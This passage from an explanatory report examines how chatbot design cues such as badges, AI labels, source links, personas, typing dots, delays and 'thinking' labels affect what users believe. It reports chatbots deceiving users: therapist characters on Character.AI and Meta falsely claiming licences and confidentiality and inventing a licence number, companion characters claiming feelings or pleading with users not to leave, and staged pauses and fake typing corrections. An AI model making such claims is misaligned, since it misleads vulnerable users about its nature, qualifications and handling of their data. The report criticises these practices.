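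X had meanwhile appealed in February 2026, according to Ecostylia's *EU fines X over blue check design, ads and researcher access*. X and Musk want the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul the decision, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support them. In *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Cook and Chan (2026) quote the department's Brett Shumate accusing the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The department also warned that the fine could have significant consequences for other American companies that offer digital services in the EU. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens and that the Commission has plenty of evidence.

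Shumate's objection is about the Commission's power over American companies and does not address what users understand. The Commission can answer that X's European company, the first addressee of its decision, is in Dublin. If the court annulled the fine for lack of jurisdiction, that would not be a finding that the badge was clear.

Other critics have questioned the Commission's motives. Tech Policy Press' *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe’s €120 Million X Decision* reports that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, who made the decision public in January, called its reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship". A critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) calls the decision an attempt to assert authority rather than to make large platforms better for society. The part of the decision about badges does not order any posts removed, which weakens the charge of censorship,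 though X did argue that imposing a verification method would restrict its own and its users' freedom of expression.

### "AI" labels next to badges

If users don't notice an "AI" label or don't understand how it relates to a badge, the label can't correct the impression that the badge creates. Meta and X both put the more important qualification in a less visible place.

| Platform | Mark | Position | Meaning |
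|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, 2025 | Blue check mark | Beside the profile picture | The profile is authentic |
| Messenger, 2025 | "AI" | Under the name, in smaller type | Software writes the messages |
| X, at the time of the decision | Blue check mark | Beside the name, in the timeline and on the profile | The account has a paid subscription and meets X's rules |
| X, at the time of the decision | "ID verified" | In a window that opens from the profile | The account has passed an identity check |

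On X, the text for accounts whose owners had shown identification differed only by the letters "ID" from the text for accounts whose owners had not. Messenger users had to notice the letters "AI" to correct what they inferred from a larger profile picture, a human name and a familiar badge. A small label is riskier in Messenger, where the inbox is full of friends, than in an app such as Claude, whose users usually expect software.

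Most survey respondents did not know what gold and grey check marks meant, which suggests that making the AI label bigger may not be enough. A user who doesn't recognise "AI" needs words such as "automated character, no person is writing". A platform could put this description where the check mark is now and show the company's name separately, for example as "run by Meta". Users could then see who runs the account without taking that as confirmation that the character is a person.

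### Source links in chatbot answers

Readers can open a source link to see whether the page supports the answer, but a verification badge does not show them what the platform checked. However, readers may take the presence of a link as proof and never open it.

An answer can also sound well sourced without providing any link. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for an application deadline but doesn't show the notice. The paper studied 368,644 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user. Software found references to research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a web address in only 1.33%.

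The gap between references to an authority and web addresses is real, but its size is uncertain. In a small manual check, only 67% of the phrases the software flagged were real references to an authority. Adjusting for this reduces the share with such references to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on the screen. In Perplexity's records, about 40% of answers with citation-like wording had no saved source.

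Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of their replies. This figure does not measure independent checking, because a user who asks "Are you sure?" is consulting the same chatbot that made the claim, and the records do not show whether anyone clicked a link or searched elsewhere.

Users questioned answers more often when the answers contained links. For answers with a web address, the ratio of replies that asked for support to replies that moved on was 1.73 times as high as for other answers, after adjustment for differences such as topic and platform. For replies that disputed the answer, the ratio was 1.86 times as high. The links may have given readers material to question, or chatbots may provide more links to people who are already sceptical. Biswas and Lin observed existing conversations, so they cannot separate these explanations.

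Experiments on source links have had mixed results. Biswas and Lin cite research suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even though the support was weak.

Whether links help on balance depends heavily on how many people open them. Suppose that, without a link, 50% of users rely on a certain wrong answer. Adding a link that does not support it raises this to 60% among people who don't open the link, while only 10% of those who do open it still rely on the answer. If c is the share who open it, the percentage who rely on the wrong answer is:

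60 × (1 − c) + 10 × c = 60 − 50c

With these invented figures, the link does more harm than good if fewer than 20% of users open it. Reliance on the wrong answer rises to 57.5% if 5% of users open the link and falls to 40% if 40% do. Chat companies can count clicks on their own links, but they would need an experiment to find the other numbers.

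## Avatars, names and personas that claim to be human

A persona can influence people even when they know they are talking to software, whereas a badge misleads only those who draw a wrong conclusion from it. Companies also often use personas where users expect a person.

### Treating software as a person while knowing what it is

According to *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, people perceive technology that acts like a person as a social actor and treat it as one. Researchers call this finding "computers are social actors", and the paper traces it to studies that Reeves and Nass published as a book in 1996. People can respond this way without believing anything false about the machine. The paper describes a later experiment in which a humanoid robot tried to influence people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version, the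 robot reported what its computer vision system had counted. In another, it said that it would be happy if the person used its guess. The appeal to its feelings was significantly more persuasive, even though the participants were looking at a robot.

Very little is needed to produce such responses. In a classic animation by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched triangles and circles move and described a chase, a conflict and an escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations. One is that people know their own minds best and use them as a model for everything else. Another is evolutionary: mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal, so it is safer to see too many agents than too few. Accounts like these are hard to test. A third explanation, specific to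 chatbots, is that until recently only people could produce long, varied and relevant replies in ordinary language, so readers tend to assume that there is a mind behind the words.

Freire and colleagues call this "linguistic pareidolia", after pareidolia, the experience of seeing faces in clouds. Someone who sees a face in a cloud knows it isn't really there, and being reminded of this doesn't make it disappear. Similarly, an AI disclosure can correct users' beliefs about who is writing without removing the impression that they are talking to a person. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, read understanding and empathy into its replies, and Freire and colleagues suggest that better chatbots may strengthen the effect.

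A study of personas has to measure whether people believe a human is writing separately from whether they respond as they would to a human. An AI disclosure addresses only that belief.

Some social responses to chatbots are useful. Freire and colleagues explain the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is sometimes the most effective way to predict its behavior. For example, a user who tells a chatbot that it has misunderstood the question will often get a better answer. Problems arise when users apply habits that suit people but not software. They may share a secret because the chatbot seems discreet, or leave a claim unchecked because checking up on a friend feels rude. The framework paper cites Marchegiani's argument that users can misapply social norms to a chatbot even when they know it is software.

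### The parts of a persona

The picture is the most obvious part of a persona. Replika shows its character as an animated figure in a room that the user can customise. Rauh and colleagues observed that the figure also stands in the background of the subscription page and reacts positively when the user buys it something.

None of the studies described here changed only a chatbot's picture and measured trust or belief, so they cannot show what effect a face has on its own. Research on human-like design in general has had mixed results. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites one study in which people forgave a chatbot's errors more readily when it was highly human-like, and another in which people who saw ChatGPT as more human-like also trusted it more. The second result is a correlation, and trusting a chatbot may also lead people to see it as more human. In a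 third study, a warm manner did not make people more willing to accept chatbots.

Using a chatbot's name is weak evidence of what a user believes about it, since people also name their robot vacuum cleaners. The effect of a name depends partly on the profile text around it. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the texts that users had written for 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them. On the chat screen, people see an icon, a tagline, the username of the character's creator and an opening message the creator wrote. A profile page adds a description, suggested opening lines and a count of interactions.

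| Feature of the text | 1,468 popular characters | 1,000 random characters |
|---|---|---|
| States a gender | 88% | 76% |
| States an age | 23% | 16% |
| Sets up an intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Includes a character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

Kieserman and colleagues analysed what creators wrote, not what the characters said in conversation. They found that creators mostly present characters as possible partners, but they did not count how many characters claim to be human. Some parts of the screen make it easier to see that a character is invented. Few people will think that a hero from a Japanese comic is typing to them, especially when the username of the fan who created him is shown above.

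A persona is harder to recognise as fiction when it appears among real contacts. In June 2025, a group of consumer, privacy and labour organisations complained to American regulators about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), describes how Meta recommended AI characters as accounts to message and listed their chats beside users' chats with friends and family. It quotes a journalist who found an AI therapist's messages in the same Instagram inbox as her conversations with old friends and her mother.

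After the testers stopped chatting, Character.AI sent them emails promoting ten different therapist characters, the last of them 18 days later. It wrote in the subject line that a therapy bot had sent a message and showed part of the message in the preview. According to the complaint, placing chats among personal messages makes people more likely to trust a character and return to it. This is plausible and matches what former Meta researcher Alison Lee told Reuters about the "Big sis Billie" case, but the testers did not measure how ordinary users responded.

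First-person speech can directly contradict a disclosure. For its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested Character.AI with accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. Characters clearly stated many times that they were not human, but every test account also had several conversations in which characters claimed to be real or to have feelings or human experiences. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked a character whether it ever dreamed about them, it replied, "Yes, I dream about you quite often, actually." The assessment does not report what share of replies contained such claims, and the testers were looking for harmful behaviour. It does show that a character can make these claims even after truthfully saying it is not human.

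### Human-like features in five companion apps

The audit by Rauh and colleagues better shows which human-like features are common. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five with the most users that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their characters. One researcher recorded a scripted visit to each app in three rounds: signing up, using the app for free, and using it with a subscription. All the researchers annotated the first round, and two independently annotated each app in the later rounds. They disagreed about only five of the 171 annotations for human-like design.

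| What the app presented | Annotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions, hunger or other internal states | 61 | 36% |
| Physical action in the real world | 46 | 27% |
| Other human-like features | 38 | 22% |
| A claim to understand the user's emotions | 15 | 9% |
| A personal history in the physical world | 11 | 6% |

Paradot had 58 annotations, Replika 51, Nomi 25, HiWaifu 19 and Linky 18. The physical actions included proposing to go out for coffee or take a walk together. Characters also tended to express a bond with the user very early. When the researchers said they would cancel and delete the app, Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply".

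These are counts of what the researchers noticed, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see each feature. An app with more screens gives annotators more to record, and a character that mentions its feelings in every message could produce fewer annotations than one with many different features. The audit also didn't compare the apps with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Still, the apps presented characters as having feelings far more often than they gave them a human past. This is a problem for AI disclosures, because a user who thinks software can have feelings can believe both "you are talking to AI" and "I would miss you." The sentence about human emotion that New York dropped from its notice would have addressed this belief.

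### A warm chatbot beside a web search button

A friendly tone is easier to study than a whole persona because researchers can change the tone and keep the facts the same. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did this in an experiment where people could check the answers. They recruited participants through Prolific and analysed results from 199 people aged 19 to 78.

Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three, in a random order. Participants could ask the chatbot more, press a button that opened Google's results, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants to remember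 whether they had checked the answers.

Half of the study design concerned tone. One group saw neutral answers, and the other saw the same answers rewritten with emotional words and emojis. The rewritten answers began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Both versions had the same links and facts.

| Outcome | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to neutral | Statistically significant? |
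|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | 2.05 | Yes |
| Agreeing with a right answer | 1.93 | No, narrowly |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | No |
| Opening an ordinary web page | 0.55 | No |
| Opening another AI tool | 1.27 | No |

The odds come from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical models. For agreement with wrong answers, the coefficient for warmth is 0.72, which means warmth multiplies the odds by e^0.72, or 2.05. For an average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the same model gives log-odds of −0.60 with the neutral chatbot and −0.60 + 0.72 = 0.12 with the warm one, which are chances of about 35% and 53% of agreeing with a wrong answer. Even if the 35% is exact, the 53% is imprecise and could be anywhere from about 37% to 68%.

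Yazan and colleagues describe the influence of warmth as indirect. It did not measurably change how often people checked or how often they were right overall, but it made them more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. They suggest that a friendly tone may more easily sway people who are uncertain. People could accept more wrong answers from the chatbot without clearly getting more questions wrong because every question had two other wrong options, and some of those who followed the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen one of them. It is also possible that accuracy did fall, but the experiment was too small to detect it.

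In the table, the estimated effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Only the effect on wrong answers was significant, mainly because of chance and a small difference in size. When the researchers combined all the answers, the effect was not significant. The table therefore does not show that warmth works specifically on wrong answers. A simpler reading is that warmth may make people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps them when it is right and harms them when it is wrong.

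The experiment also does not rule out an effect of warmth on checking. The range for the warm group's odds of opening an ordinary web page runs from about a tenth of the neutral group's odds to three times as high. Differences between participants were much clearer, with 82 opening such pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who generally trusted chatbots were much less likely to open them. Placing a search button beside the answer evidently did not get everyone to use it.

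The experiment may have understated the effect of warmth for two reasons. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. They also answered only six questions, whereas people can form a relationship with a companion app over months. However, the questions were deliberately difficult, and people may be harder to influence on subjects they know.

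The page in this experiment called the chatbot a chatbot throughout. The experiment did not depend on participants mistaking it for a human, and an AI disclosure would have given them no new information. An error warning would at least have been relevant, but the experiment did not include one.

### Character.AI's "therapists"

When a character claims a qualification, it gives users a reason to trust its answers as well as the character itself. The complaint led by the Consumer Federation of America, dated 10 June 2025, focuses on such claims. It went to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

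A search for "licensed therapist" on Character.AI brought up many results. The most popular was called "Therapist" and had the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy). It had 46 million interactions, a count of messages rather than people. The complaint also names two trauma therapist characters and mentions around sixty other therapy characters.

When the testers asked "Therapist" whether it was licensed, it said it held two counselling qualifications. When they asked for a licence number, it replied that its code of ethics did not allow it to give one. It introduced itself by saying it had worked in therapy since 1999. A tester then asked whether private information would be safe, and it answered, "Anything you share with me is confidential", with an exception for legal demands such as a subpoena. But Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company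 to use what people typed to train models, develop products and market its services.

A notice on the same screen contradicted the tagline: "This is not a real person or licensed professional." It added that nothing in the chat was a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment. But it was in smaller type than the tagline and visible only during the first exchanges. By the time a user had described a problem and thought to ask about qualifications, the notice could be gone, leaving the character's answer as the only one on the screen. The emails inviting people back to the chat also omitted the notice.

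#### Who makes the claim

A user wrote the "licensed CBT therapist" tagline. To check whether such claims come only from careless creators, the Consumer Federation of America's testers created their own trauma therapist and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. It still told them that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a number. The testers found nobody with that number in the state social work board's register. One conversation with one character cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a truthful description is not enough to prevent false claims. Creators supply a few short texts, and the company's model generates everything after the greeting.

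On Meta's AI Studio, where people also create chatbots, the company's software suggests a name and tagline. When the testers asked a popular therapy character there about its licence, it claimed to be licensed in Washington, D.C., New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" to verified details, which led to a page that did not exist. The offer alone might reassure a user who did not click the link.

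#### The company's reply

404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports on the complaint but includes no response from Character.AI. The company had already answered a similar accusation from the American Psychological Association, whose chief executive, Arthur Evans, objected to chatbots that misrepresent themselves as human and as licensed professionals. According to Futurism, a Character.AI spokesperson pointed to a disclaimer at the bottom of every chat, which states that the chatbot is not a real person and that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Character.AI had strengthened this wording after a lawsuit in October 2024.

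This fiction notice is separate from the one about licences that the complaint quotes. The instruction to "treat everything as fiction" suits the site's many pirates, princes and comic-book heroes, because people who write to them are playing a part. It works less well for a therapist character. Someone who tells it about their depression is describing their real life and may act on the reply, which is hard to do while treating it as fiction.

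The instruction also does not correct the claim about confidentiality. A user who takes it seriously may conclude that the therapist, the office and the licence are invented, but will not learn that the company can read and reuse what they type even though the character is fictional. The user needs a separate statement, such as "Character.AI stores this chat and may use it", when they ask about confidentiality.

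#### What has changed

Shortly before the complaint was filed, Meta changed its chatbots to answer questions about being a licensed therapist with a fixed statement that they were not, according to 404 Media. The change was crude, since characters unrelated to therapy gave the same statement when a user mentioned the words "licensed therapist". But it put the correction in the reply, where a user who asks the question is most likely to see it.

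The best-documented change at Character.AI concerns who may use the service. In late October 2025, after more lawsuits and public criticism, the company announced that it would bar people under 18, and Kieserman and colleagues note that it has since restricted younger users' access. An age limit protects minors if it works, but it does not correct a false licence shown to an adult.

*No License Required*, by Hengesbach and Winters, published by the Consumer Federation of America in January 2026, reported on conversations with five of Character.AI's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. It found weak guardrails, excessive agreement with users and insufficient privacy protection. Its cover quotes some of the chatbots' lines, including "I've lived pieces of this too". That line suggests human experiences shared with the user rather than a qualification, so a disclosure that the therapist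 is not licensed would not contradict it.

NPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that state investigators still found chatbots on Character.AI claiming to be licensed medical professionals. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, covered a separate lawsuit by Kentucky and could not reproduce the behaviour it describes after the company had added safety measures. That test concerned encouragement of self-harm, so it does not show whether characters still claim licences. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported on 13 October that Character.AI was bankrupt after significant revenue problems and lawsuits over the deaths of minors.

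### Whether human-like design is deceptive in itself

False licence numbers are easy to condemn, but people disagree much more about human faces, first-person speech and expressions of affection in products openly presented as AI. In their framework paper, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani argue that these features can be deceptive too. They say a human face on a machine "shows the false", and a phrase such as "I think" hides the truth about how the system works. They propose four levels, based on what a system claims about itself.

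| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that does not speak | Machine-like tools |
| 1 | Human-like features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is "just a robot" | Most products |
| 2 | Aims of its own, without correcting users who believe in them | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
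| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | A chatbot that tells a suicidal person it would miss them | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

They place Replika at Level 3 because its characters claim to love and miss their users, and consider it debatable whether relief from loneliness justifies this. At every level, they want companies to get consent through a conversation about the product's aims, methods and risks, rather than in the terms of service. They present the scheme as a draft for designers to discuss, and have not tested whether people are more misled at higher levels.

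The scheme has two weaknesses. First, the paper defines deception as a deliberate act but also applies the word to designers who add human-like features without thinking about their effect. People can mislead others by accident, but calling this deception implies an intent that the design alone cannot prove. Second, the levels depend on what a system says, not on what its users believe. In the paper's own example, a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" reaches Level 3, but returns to Level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and cannot love things. If people respond socially to machines that they know to be machines, this admission may change the level without changing the machine's influence on them. It is also unclear how to classify a Character.AI therapist whose messages contradict the notice that it is not a real person.

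Babel and colleagues also cite researchers who focus on the user's beliefs. Tarsney considers an AI system deceptive when it leads people away from beliefs they would otherwise endorse. Wu argues that deception by an artificial companion depends on its design, the user's vulnerability and whether the user accepts a false picture of the world. On either account, the same character could deceive one person and only entertain another.

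This does not rule out that users choose immersion knowingly. Kieserman and colleagues also analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users. Many described the chatbots as partners in writing a story or playing a romance, and they were far more likely to complain that filters interrupted a scene than that a character had gone too far. One said that practising difficult situations helped because it was AI and nobody could get hurt. A reminder in every message would spoil the immersion that such users want.

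People who post in a forum about an AI platform almost certainly know it is AI, so their posts are poor evidence about people who do not know. Thongbue Wongbandue, who kept asking "Big sis Billie" whether she was real, would probably never have posted in such a forum. Knowing that a character is AI also does not guarantee that people can control how much they use it. Some posters shared screenshots showing more than 19 hours on Character.AI in a day, and one who had averaged almost seven hours said it had made them lonelier.

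A user's agreement to a story also has limits. Someone who wants a character to say "I love you" has not agreed to a false statement about privacy, and someone who picks a therapist from a list of characters may want help rather than a story. The argument that users chose a story is weaker still when Meta puts characters in an ordinary inbox, because people open that inbox to talk to people they know.

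One possible compromise is to let characters stay in role until a user sincerely asks whether they are human, qualified or bound by confidentiality, and then have them answer truthfully. Software cannot always tell a sincere question from a line in a scene, since someone playing a patient may also ask to see a licence. Staying in role when the question is sincere is the more serious mistake, because a person looking for treatment may rely on a licence that does not exist. Breaking role unnecessarily, as Meta's characters did when they recited the therapist statement at random, briefly interrupts the story.

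## Typing indicators, delays and streamed text

A chatbot with no face and a plain name can still seem like a person because of the way its text arrives. People have learned from messaging apps that a pause with moving dots means somebody is typing, and many chatbots show the same pause and dots.

### From "send" to the last word

When a user presses "send", the app passes the message to the model, usually with the earlier conversation. The model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one after another. Most chat products stream the answer, which means that they show each token soon after the model generates it. The user waits for the first token and then watches the rest arrive. If d is the delay before the first token, n the number of tokens and r the number that appear per second, then:

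time until the answer is complete = d + n ÷ r

A 300-word answer in English is roughly 400 tokens. With a 2-second delay and a rate of 25 tokens per second, it finishes after 2 + 400 ÷ 25 = 18 seconds. That rate is about 19 words per second, several times faster than most people read. If the illustrative 600-pixel chat view shows ten words to a line and follows the newest line, a notice at the top would scroll out of sight about 13 seconds after the answer's first word appears, while the user is still reading the first few lines.

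Until the first token arrives, an app has to show that it is working, or users may think it has crashed. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) list the signals that the main products used in May 2025. ChatGPT had a pulsing black dot, Claude a pulsing star-like shape and Meta AI a spinning wheel.

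Designers developed typing indicators for conversations between people, to help them take turns and see when the other person was typing, according to *From Seconds to Sentiments* (Kim, Shams and Kim, 2025). The dots look like an ordinary loading icon, but in those conversations they mean that someone is typing. No one is typing when a chatbot shows them, so they can truthfully mean only that a reply is on its way.

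### Honest and staged signals

The same signal can be honest or staged, depending on what the software is doing when it appears.

| What the user sees | Honest when | Staged when |
|---|---|---|
| Moving dots or a pulsing cursor | The model has not produced any text yet | The reply is ready and the software is holding it back |
| Text that appears bit by bit | The software shows tokens as they arrive | The software replays a finished reply at typing speed |
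| A word typed, deleted and replaced | The model has revised its answer | The software inserted a mistake in order to remove it |
| A "thinking" label | The model is generating its working | The label covers a fixed pause, or text that played no part in the answer |

Companies have deliberately delayed chatbot replies in real products. Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it replied unnaturally fast. Users cannot tell from the screen whether a reply was held back or took that long to produce.

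Typing dots can mislead even if they appear only while the model is working, because they suggest that a person is typing, especially in an app where the same dots appear when the user's friends type. A staged delay can mislead even users who know the chatbot is software, by making it seem to have worked harder than it did.

### Early experiments with novices and experienced users

Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly asked whether delays and typing dots made simple customer-service chatbots feel more natural. In *The Chatbot is typing*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) tested two designs of typing indicator in an online experiment. Graphical indicators increased social presence, the sense of being in contact with another person, but only among people new to chatbots. They described these results as preliminary.

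The team then studied delays in a laboratory with 202 people from a university's student pool. Participants asked a chatbot for a cheaper mobile phone plan, and it replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. The team told everyone in the instructions that it was a chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated its social presence on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Effect of the delay on social presence | 95% confidence interval |
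|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | +0.69 | 0.14 to 1.23 |
| Had used chatbots before | −0.51 | −1.02 to −0.01 |

The delay made the chatbot feel more like a human contact to novices and less like one to experienced users. The two groups rated the slow chatbot almost the same, but experienced users rated the instant one 1.13 points higher than novices did. According to the researchers, novices expected the pace of a human conversation, while experienced users expected an immediate reply and found the delay odd.

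These results are now mainly of historical interest. Experienced users in that study expected immediate replies because the chatbots they knew usually gave them. People who use today's models are used to waiting several seconds, or longer for a hard question, so a short delay may no longer surprise them. The broader finding that the effect of a timing cue depends on what the user expects probably still holds.

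### What the dots do during a long wait

More recent work suggests that typing indicators matter mainly when a reply is slow. Kim and colleagues showed 214 students a recorded conversation between a customer and a hotel's booking chatbot. The chatbot replied instantly, after 5 seconds or after 20 seconds, with or without moving dots. Without dots, average satisfaction was 5.67 out of 7 for instant replies and 5.62 after 5 seconds, but only 4.40 after 20 seconds. Dots raised the 20-second average to 5.45 and made no significant difference to the other two.

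Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to social presence, since the dots made the slow chatbot feel more human and people forgive a human for taking time. A simpler possibility is that the dots helped by showing viewers that the system had not broken down, which a spinning wheel might also have done without suggesting a person. The experiment compared dots only with an empty screen, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

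Maslych and colleagues compared human-like and mechanical signals in spoken conversations with virtual reality characters. Each character responded after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait it did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or touched its chin and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The gestures and phrases made the characters seem quicker to respond, particularly during long waits, while the loading icon had no significant effect. This supports the view that making a signal human-like has an effect of its own. But a character with a body and a voice may raise expectations that a text box does not, so the result may not apply to typing dots.

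In a further study of complaints about a hotel bill, Kim and colleagues found that a moderate delay made people more willing to use a chatbot if it also expressed sympathy. They conclude that deliberately delaying replies can improve customers' opinions. This is useful advice for a company that wants satisfied customers, but both the delay and the sympathy are artificial.

### Waiting makes an answer seem more thoughtful

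Delays can also change what people think of the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues tested this on 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each completed three tasks with GPT-4o, either creative ones, such as writing a slogan, or ones that called for advice, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to leave a job to become an artist.

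Each participant always waited the same time for the first token, about 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then streamed at 25 tokens per second for everyone. During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label. The researchers created the delay by holding the model's text in their server's memory until the set time had passed.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated them less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 compared with 6.44). The paper's abstract says the 2-second answers also seemed less useful than the 20-second ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. The significant differences were modest, each with a Cohen's d of about 0.3. The same model wrote all the answers, and the researchers assigned the delays at random, so the longer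 wait raised the ratings without improving the answers.

Participants' comments suggest a reason. Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and this was more common after longer waits. Another 45% said the delay made little or no difference to them, and 14% suspected a technical fault. One person in the 20-second group said the wait "made me question if my internet cut off".

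Tan and colleagues connect the ratings to the "effort heuristic", the habit of judging quality by how much effort something seems to have taken. The habit works fairly well with people, since a colleague who spends a day on a report has usually thought about it more than one who spends ten minutes. It has some basis with AI too, because some models give better answers by taking longer to work through a hard problem. But a wait can also come from a busy server, a slow connection or a designer's decision, and users see the same pulsing cursor in every case.

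A pause before an answer suggests that the chatbot has already been careful, which can weaken a footer warning users to check the answer. A wrong answer that arrives after nine seconds may therefore get less scrutiny than the same answer after two.

That last step is still a hypothesis. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, and people sent and copied about as many messages whatever the delay. The experiments on persuasion showed that trust ratings are a poor guide to reliance, so this result does not rule out an effect on it. But Tan and colleagues planted no errors and did not record whether anyone checked an answer elsewhere. They also did not vary a warning along with the delay, so they could not see whether one weakens the other.

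Tan and colleagues expect that the effect may also fade as people get used to fast models and stop treating a quick answer as a shallow one.

#### Whether to add a delay on purpose

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow replies. They think a delay caused by real computation needs little ethical justification, but that a company using timing to influence users should explain the timing or let users control it. They relate staged hesitation and slowed text to "performative deliberation", a dark pattern they take from *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025).

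The case for a deliberate pause is stronger if it gives the user time to think, though only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay said they had used it to plan or reread. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) explores another purpose, a chatbot that varies its pace with the conversation so that it seems to listen. Because that design aims to give an impression of attention, the user has even more reason to know that the silence is artificial. A line such as "We add a short pause before replies" would disclose the delay, but it would probably also remove some of the benefit the company wanted.

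### Invented hesitation and typing errors

Some designs imitate human typing as well as the wait for a reply. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built a chatbot that could pause between words, type something wrong, move the cursor back and correct it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the text. The software then swapped in synonyms or added unnecessary words at random points and corrected them as the user watched, so the corrections had nothing to do with whether the answer was true.

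The researchers recruited 20 people but analysed data from only 11, mainly because others had not finished all the conversations. Each person chatted about hobbies with three versions of the chatbot and rated them on five-point scales.

| Version | Naturalness | Human-likeness | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, no imitation | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3 people |
| Hesitation only | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2 people |
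| Hesitation and self-editing | 3.0 | 2.9 | 6 people |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and with 11 people the experiment could have detected only very large ones. Participants' choices of favourite are also weak evidence, since they would have been nearly tied if two people had chosen differently. Hesitation alone had the lowest ratings, so slowing text down does not reliably make it seem human.

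In their comments, people who liked the self-editing version called it "genuine" and "smarter", and one said the slower replies felt "more humane". Another participant found it "creepy" that the chatbot seemed to be imitating human behaviour. A third suggested hiding the corrections because they looked unusual. All three versions also gave repetitive answers or lost track of the conversation, so some complaints had nothing to do with typing.

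Zhou and Hu say their results suggest that trustworthiness improved, but trust was not among the eight qualities that participants rated. They also report that participants valued self-editing as a sign of intelligence and the ability to correct errors. This response is the most worrying for anyone designing an error warning, because a user who sees a chatbot fix a word may conclude that it checks its work, when the software inserted the mistake in order to fix it.

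The experiment also concealed who was writing. Participants knew each version only as a "partner" that could be a human or an AI. A waiting screen appeared to connect them for 5 to 15 seconds, because an instant connection might have revealed the chatbot. The researchers told participants about the AI at the end. In a real product, a staged connection, hesitation and typing errors would together undermine an AI disclosure.

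### "Thinking" labels and visible reasoning

Many newer products show text while the user waits. Reasoning models generate a long working text, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the app may show this text or a summary of it under a label such as "Thinking". The label is an honest progress signal if it appears while the model is generating the trace, but the text on the screen does not necessarily explain the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which reasoning traces did not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries rather than the original traces.

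#### A five-second panel

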